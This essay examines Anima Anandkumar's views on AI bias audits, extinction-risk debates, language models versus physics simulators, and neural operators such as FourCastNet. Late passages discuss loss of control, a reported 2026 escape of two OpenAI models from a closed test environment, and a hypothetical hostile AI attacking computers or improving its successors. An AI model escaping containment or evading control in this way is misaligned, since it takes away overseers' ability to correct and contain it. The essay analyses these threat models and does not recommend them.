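Anandkumar's first remedy in 2022 was to test systems on enough data and publish the results before launching them at scale. Because companies have an incentive to hype their products, she wanted regulators and nonprofits involved. She wanted different rules for different fields, with the strictest for safety-critical ones such as health care and transport. She also backed the National AI Research Resource, a US plan to provide academics with public computing power.

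Publicity may have led the companies in *Gender Shades* to improve. According to Communications of the ACM, the follow-up doesn't prove that the original audit caused the improvements, but it does show that improvement was possible. In the British case, the police chiefs knew about the bias and still went back to the setting that produced more leads, which shows why disclosure also needs rules behind it. US regulators had more effect when they barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years, after false matches led staff to confront innocent customers. In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* announced new laws and an independent watchdog for police use, which is the kind of field-specific regulation Anandkumar had asked for.

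A disclosure also has to describe the version of the system that people use. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that UK police were running an old version of their software and that later versions had improved. The disclosure has to reach users, too. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), summarising a Guardian story, reports that some investigators didn't know a match was only a lead that needed further enquiries.

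Public computing power would have made little difference in these cases. The Congress test cost $12.33, and *Gender Shades* mainly required a better set of photographs. Anandkumar's case for public computing power is stronger for large language models, which academics can rarely afford to build or retrain.

Disclosure alone cannot reveal failures that nobody has tested for. Before *Gender Shades*, a careful company might have tested its system on IJB-A, a US government face dataset designed to be geographically diverse. It covered 500 people, including 22 darker-skinned women (4.4 per cent). A system that got a third of these women wrong would have lost only about 1.5 percentage points of overall accuracy, and the company could have published its score honestly without noticing the problem.

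Testing more groups helps, but the number of trials needed rises fast. To be 95 per cent sure that a group's error rate is below 1 per cent, a tester needs about 300 trials without an error, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. NIST compares 50 groups by region of birth, age and sex, which would take 15,000 trials. Testing each group with five kinds of lighting and four kinds of camera would take 300,000. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) also warn that audits can harm the people they are meant to protect, a particular concern with data as sensitive as faces.

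Companies should list what they have not tested, and someone should keep collecting failures after launch. Anandkumar asked for part of this when she called on companies to disclose which types of data their systems don't work on. Starting with a small launch would also help, which puts her closer to supporting staged release than her 2019 attack on OpenAI might suggest. That attack is compatible with staged release if outside researchers get access before the public.

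### Scale, speed and irreversibility

Anandkumar worried about bias because of its scale, its speed and the chance that nobody could undo the damage. People who worry about catastrophic risk often give the same reasons, so the two concerns overlap, but the mechanisms differ. She described many separate decisions going wrong, perhaps without the operator noticing, whereas in a loss of control a capable system pursues a goal that people can no longer correct. In her remarks on bias, she neither endorsed nor rejected the possibility of such a loss of control.

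The interviewer asked Anandkumar whether people could discontinue an AI system once it was embedded, and whether they could safely interrupt an AI agent. Both questions are central to work on loss of control. She answered by talking about transparency, licences and the disclosure of failures, and did not say whether anyone could switch the system off.

She also did not say which effects of biased AI would be irreversible. The British police raised their threshold and lowered it again a month later, so the setting was easy to change, but the forces' reliance on the extra leads was harder to undo.

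## Language models, physical testing and extinction risk after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months people were publicly debating whether AI could cause human extinction. Anandkumar mostly kept talking about science. Her subjects in the January 2023 TWIML AI podcast episode *How LLMs and Generative AI are Revolutionizing AI for Science* (2023) included protein folding, weather prediction and a framework for training agents in Minecraft.

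### Her record during the extinction debates

That March, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. On 30 May, as Goudarzi (2023) reported, more than 350 people signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

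Eleven days earlier, Anandkumar and Hassabis had spoken on a panel before PCAST, a council of outside experts that advises the US president on science. According to PCAST's minutes, *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2023), her whole talk was about what AI could do for research. Her team had trained a language model on viral and bacterial genomes instead of English. After further training on coronavirus variants from the first year of the pandemic, it predicted later ones, including delta and omicron. Caltech quotes her closing call for "a foundation model for science", meaning one broad model that researchers could adapt to many fields. Hassabis ended his talk by discussing ethics and safety. The minutes leave out the discussion afterwards, so she may have talked about risk there.

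Anandkumar does not seem to have made any widely reported statement on human extinction from AI or on the two 2023 letters. She may have commented on social media or in an untranscribed talk, and the lack of press reports is not evidence of what she thinks.

Anandkumar also has no reported position on SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. Opponents told the governor in *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* that it would stifle open-source AI. One copy of that letter lists 228 signers, and Anandkumar is not among them. Her older views don't show which side she would have taken. She had defended open research in the GPT-2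 dispute and wanted different rules for different fields, which fits the opponents' case, but she had also wanted companies to test systems before launching them, which fits the supporters'.

The extinction debate returned in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in a post that spread far beyond the field. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes public panic at learning that leading researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent, 20 per cent or more. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon. According to Fortune (2026), Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent and said his company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that Emil Michael,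 the Pentagon's technology chief, dismissed the warning as a "doom loop" and thought that markets and cooperation between industry and government could reduce the harms.

Anandkumar's reported remarks that autumn were again about science. At the Hindustan Times Leadership Summit on 12 November, she predicted that the important breakthroughs of the next few years would come from scientific discovery, with AI connecting several disciplines, according to Hindustan Times' *Frontier language models, 'autonomous AI scientist', and more* (2026). The newspaper's *Caltech's Anima Anandkumar says speed just part of AI's story in science* (2026) reported that she stressed accuracy as well as speed. The headline of a third Hindustan Times article, *Junk LLM obsession and use AI to better understand the world* (2026), sounds much harsher, but the summary beneath it does not attribute the phrase to her.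 The summary describes her talk as a corrective to the industry's obsession with chatbots and autonomous agents.

### The claim that extinction talk distracts

Anandkumar attacks hype and worries about biased decisions, but there is no known record of her making the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. The investor Martin Casado made it in a statement for the US Senate, writing that unsubstantiated fears might divert attention and resources from problems such as cybersecurity and consumer data protection.

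Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more anyway. So the claim looks wrong about public opinion. It could still be right about legislators' time or research budgets, which a survey of this kind can't measure.

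### The argument in *Dædalus*

Anandkumar's fullest statement on language models since ChatGPT is her 2026 essay in *Dædalus*. Her argument there runs roughly like this:

1. Scientists already have plenty of ideas. The time and cost of testing them in the physical world is what holds science back.
2. An AI system that produces more ideas, without showing which ones work, only adds to the testing.
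3. Text alone is unlikely to teach a model enough physics to tell which ones work.
4. Models that learn only from examples struggle to extrapolate, meaning to make correct predictions for cases unlike those examples, and are typically overconfident when they try.
5. Discovery means going beyond known examples.
6. So language models are "not the complete answer", and AI will help most by simulating physics well enough to reduce the need for experiments.

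In *AI + Science*, slides for a US government advisory committee, Anandkumar (2024) had already named simulation and physical experiments as the bottleneck, each taking weeks to months. In her TED talk, *AI that connects the digital and physical worlds*, she said language models "cannot attack the hard part of science, which is simulating the necessary physics". She had made part of this case in 2023, before she started her company, when she told PCAST that conventional simulations were too expensive and that neural operators could speed them up.

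An example shows how much the second premise matters. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 ideas a year and one idea in 100 works. It will make about one discovery a year whether it has 1,000 ideas to choose from or 100,000. Now suppose it has 10,000 ideas, of which 100 work, and a simulator that passes 90 per cent of the good ones and 5 per cent of the bad ones. That leaves 90 good ideas and 495 bad ones. If the laboratory tests only these, about 15 of its 100 tests that year will succeed.

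The gain comes from sorting the ideas, which can be done without physics. A language model trained on the literature might identify reactions that have already failed or compounds that resemble known poisons. If it raised the success rate from one in 100 to three in 100, it would triple the laboratory's output without simulating anything. Anandkumar accepts that such models have had some success in predicting chemical syntheses and finding new uses for drugs. Her conclusion still holds, because "not the complete answer" is a modest claim, but the version in her TED talk is too strong if it means that language models can help only by generating ideas.

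### How a neural operator learns physics

Her remedy is the neural operator, and the basic mathematics is fairly simple. Suppose someone heats a metal rod unevenly and wants to know the temperature it settles at. The input is a function, the heat f(y) applied at each point y, and so is the output, the temperature u(x) at each point x. For simple equations like this one, the solution has the form

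u(x) = ∫ G(x, y) f(y) dy

where G(x, y), called a Green's function, is the effect at x of a unit of heat applied at y. A neural operator learns a function like G from examples. Weather and most other interesting processes are nonlinear, so their solutions can't be written as one such integral. The network therefore stacks several layers, each of the form

next v(x) = σ(∫ κ(x, y) v(y) dy)

where κ is the part it learns and σ is a simple nonlinear function. A computer can approximate the integral by adding up values at whatever points it has, which is why the same network can work on a coarse grid or a fine one.

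Developers can also train the network on physical laws. For example, the temperature u of a cooling rod obeys ∂u/∂t = k ∂²u/∂x², where k depends on the metal. Developers put the network's prediction into both sides and measure the difference, called the residual. Adding the residual to the quantity that training minimises penalises the network for violating the equation, even at points where nobody has data. Anandkumar argues that this improves extrapolation and lets researchers verify what the AI proposes, "minimizing or even eliminating" the need for physical prototypes.

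A prediction with zero residual obeys the equation, but the equation may still describe the world wrongly. This is a small worry for a pipe or a wing, because engineers have tested the equations of fluid flow for a very long time. But nobody has an equation for whether a new drug will harm a patient's liver, so "eliminating" is much too hopeful there.

### Weather, catheters and 2.2 million materials

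The best-known result is FourCastNet, a weather model that Anandkumar's team trained on about 50,000 samples from roughly forty years of reconstructed global weather. It predicts the weather six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next one, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. Anandkumar told PCAST that it was about 45,000 times faster than conventional models, and in the essay she says its accuracy is competitive with theirs.

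The speed is useful because weather is chaotic. A tiny error in today's measurements can change whether a storm appears in next week's forecast, so forecasters run the model many times from slightly different starting points and count how often the storm appears. An outcome with a one in 1,000 chance will probably not appear in 50 runs, but it should appear about ten times in 10,000.

FourCastNet predicted Hurricanes Lee and Beryl several days before traditional models did, although its training data contained few hurricanes. Anandkumar writes that a few successes aren't enough for a definitive scientific claim, and that some AI weather models cannot forecast "gray swans", storms so rare that the training data contain none. The successes are still a difficulty for her fourth premise, because the model learned mainly from data and did well on rare events. She answers that the data already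 had physics in them, since the reconstruction combines satellite observations with physical models, and that a hurricane has a distinctive signature of rising warm air that a network could learn from few examples. Her answer is plausible, but it blurs the line between data and physics. Textbooks are full of physics too, so the third premise becomes a matter of degree.

Her example of the Earth's shape is better support for building physics into AI models. Other AI weather models treat the globe as a rectangle, which distorts the regions near the poles, and over a long forecast the errors grow until the output is useless. A later version of FourCastNet works on a sphere, and its forecasts stay stable for months.

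The catheter is the clearest case of an AI design reducing the need for physical experiments. Bacteria can swim upstream through a catheter into the patient's body. The team used a neural operator to simulate how bacteria spread in the flow and to find an inner shape that would stop them. The new shape cut contamination about a hundredfold, and the team needed only one set of physical experiments instead of many rounds of trial and error. Only a clinical trial could show how many infections this reduction in contamination prevents.

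As an example of failure, she cites an announcement that AI had discovered 2.2 million new material structures. She writes that experiments later showed that many of the materials did not function as predicted. This supports her warning about untested ideas, but it is weak evidence about language models because the system responsible, Google DeepMind's GNoME, was a different kind of network. Its developers had also screened the candidates with approximate quantum-mechanical calculations. The example is therefore partly evidence against her own remedy, since a material can pass a physics calculation and still not work as predicted in the laboratory.

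She has also oversold her own work at times. In the 2024 slides, she claims that one of her physics-trained models "perfectly learns physical effects at all scales", next to an example in which the model trained on a 64-by-64 grid and predicted on a 256-by-256 grid. One example can't support "perfectly" or "all scales", and the claim is hype by the standard she set for companies in 2022.

In August 2026, on the Latent Space podcast episode *We have foundation models for language, not for physics*, she also argued that physical simulations are too large for transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. A transformer breaks its input into pieces and, in its standard form, compares every piece with every other. A simulation with 500 points in each of three directions and 500 moments in time has 62.5 billion points. If each point has five quantities, such as pressure and temperature,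 that makes about 312 billion numbers. "Forget ever having a transformer for anything of this scale," she said. She is right about a transformer that treats every number as a separate piece. But developers can group neighbouring points into larger pieces, some rival weather models use transformers, and her own essay lists a "Transformer Neural Operator".

A language model can use a simulator instead of containing the physics itself. It can write the input, run the simulation, read the result and try again, and the simulator could be one of Anandkumar's. Her argument is then a reason to build better simulators, which she wants, but weaker evidence that systems built around a language model are limited.

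### Where testing is cheap

In mathematics the first premise is false. Checking a proof takes little effort, and the famous problems stayed open because nobody had the right idea. Lean, a computer language for proofs, can check every step a language model proposes and reject bad attempts, even in vast numbers. Anandkumar knows this well, since she led the team that built LeanDojo, an open-source framework connecting language models to Lean. By late 2026 AI systems had gone from solving contest problems to proving major theorems.

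Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, draws the same contrast. AI systems have made progress on decades-old problems where checking is nearly free, by producing many candidate solutions and scoring each one. Biomedical tests are slow, costly and only partly informative. Laboratories have confirmed findings from some AI systems, but Zitnik writes that the full cycle, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, is still often anecdotal.

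Anandkumar's argument is therefore strong for catheters, materials and drugs, but weak as a claim about the limits of language models in general. A system can get further by generating and checking answers when checks are quick and inexpensive, as they are in programming as well as mathematics.

### Does costly testing limit dangerous AI?

Anandkumar has not applied this argument to extinction risk, so any connection is an inference, though a fairly natural one. If the need for experiments slows useful science, it should slow dangerous science too. An AI system trying to design a new weapon could not produce one that worked by reasoning alone, however clever it was. If each round of tests took two months and the design needed ten rounds, the work would take 20 months, during which somebody might notice. This is a good reason to doubt the fastest scenarios of AI catastrophe, in which a machine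 invents decisive new technology in days.

The need for physical testing is a poor reason to dismiss the risk altogether. Some dangerous things, such as existing pathogens, need little testing because they already work. And much of what a hostile AI system might do happens on computers, where it learns at once whether an attack has succeeded. In 2026 two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a closed test environment. The escape was nowhere near an extinction event, but it required no laboratory. Fortune reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies afterwards asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. AI research also consists largely of writing and running code, so the need for expensive chemistry experiments would do little to slow a system that was improving its successors.

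Anandkumar's own programme would further reduce the need for physical testing. Accurate simulators would replace months of experiments for anyone who had them, including people with bad intentions. The genome model she described to PCAST generated coronavirus variants that had not yet emerged. She presented this as a way to prepare drugs and vaccines, which it is, but a list of variants likely to spread could also interest somebody who wanted to make one.

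Stuart Russell's case for worrying doesn't depend on language models. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, asked how people can "maintain power, forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than us". If Anandkumar is right, language models alone will not become that powerful, at least in the physical world, and people will have more time to find an answer. But if someone combines a capable language-model agent with the fast, general physics model she wants to build, the result will be more powerful than either alone, and Russell's question will be more urgent.

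Her work on TorchLean might help with the answer. Latent Space describes it as a framework that lets programmers write a neural network inside Lean and prove facts about it, such as that its output will stay within certain bounds. Such proofs could be very useful for a network that helps control a fusion reactor, where engineers can state the safe range in numbers. They are much harder to apply to Russell's problem, because nobody has yet written down human values precisely enough to prove that a machine will respect them.
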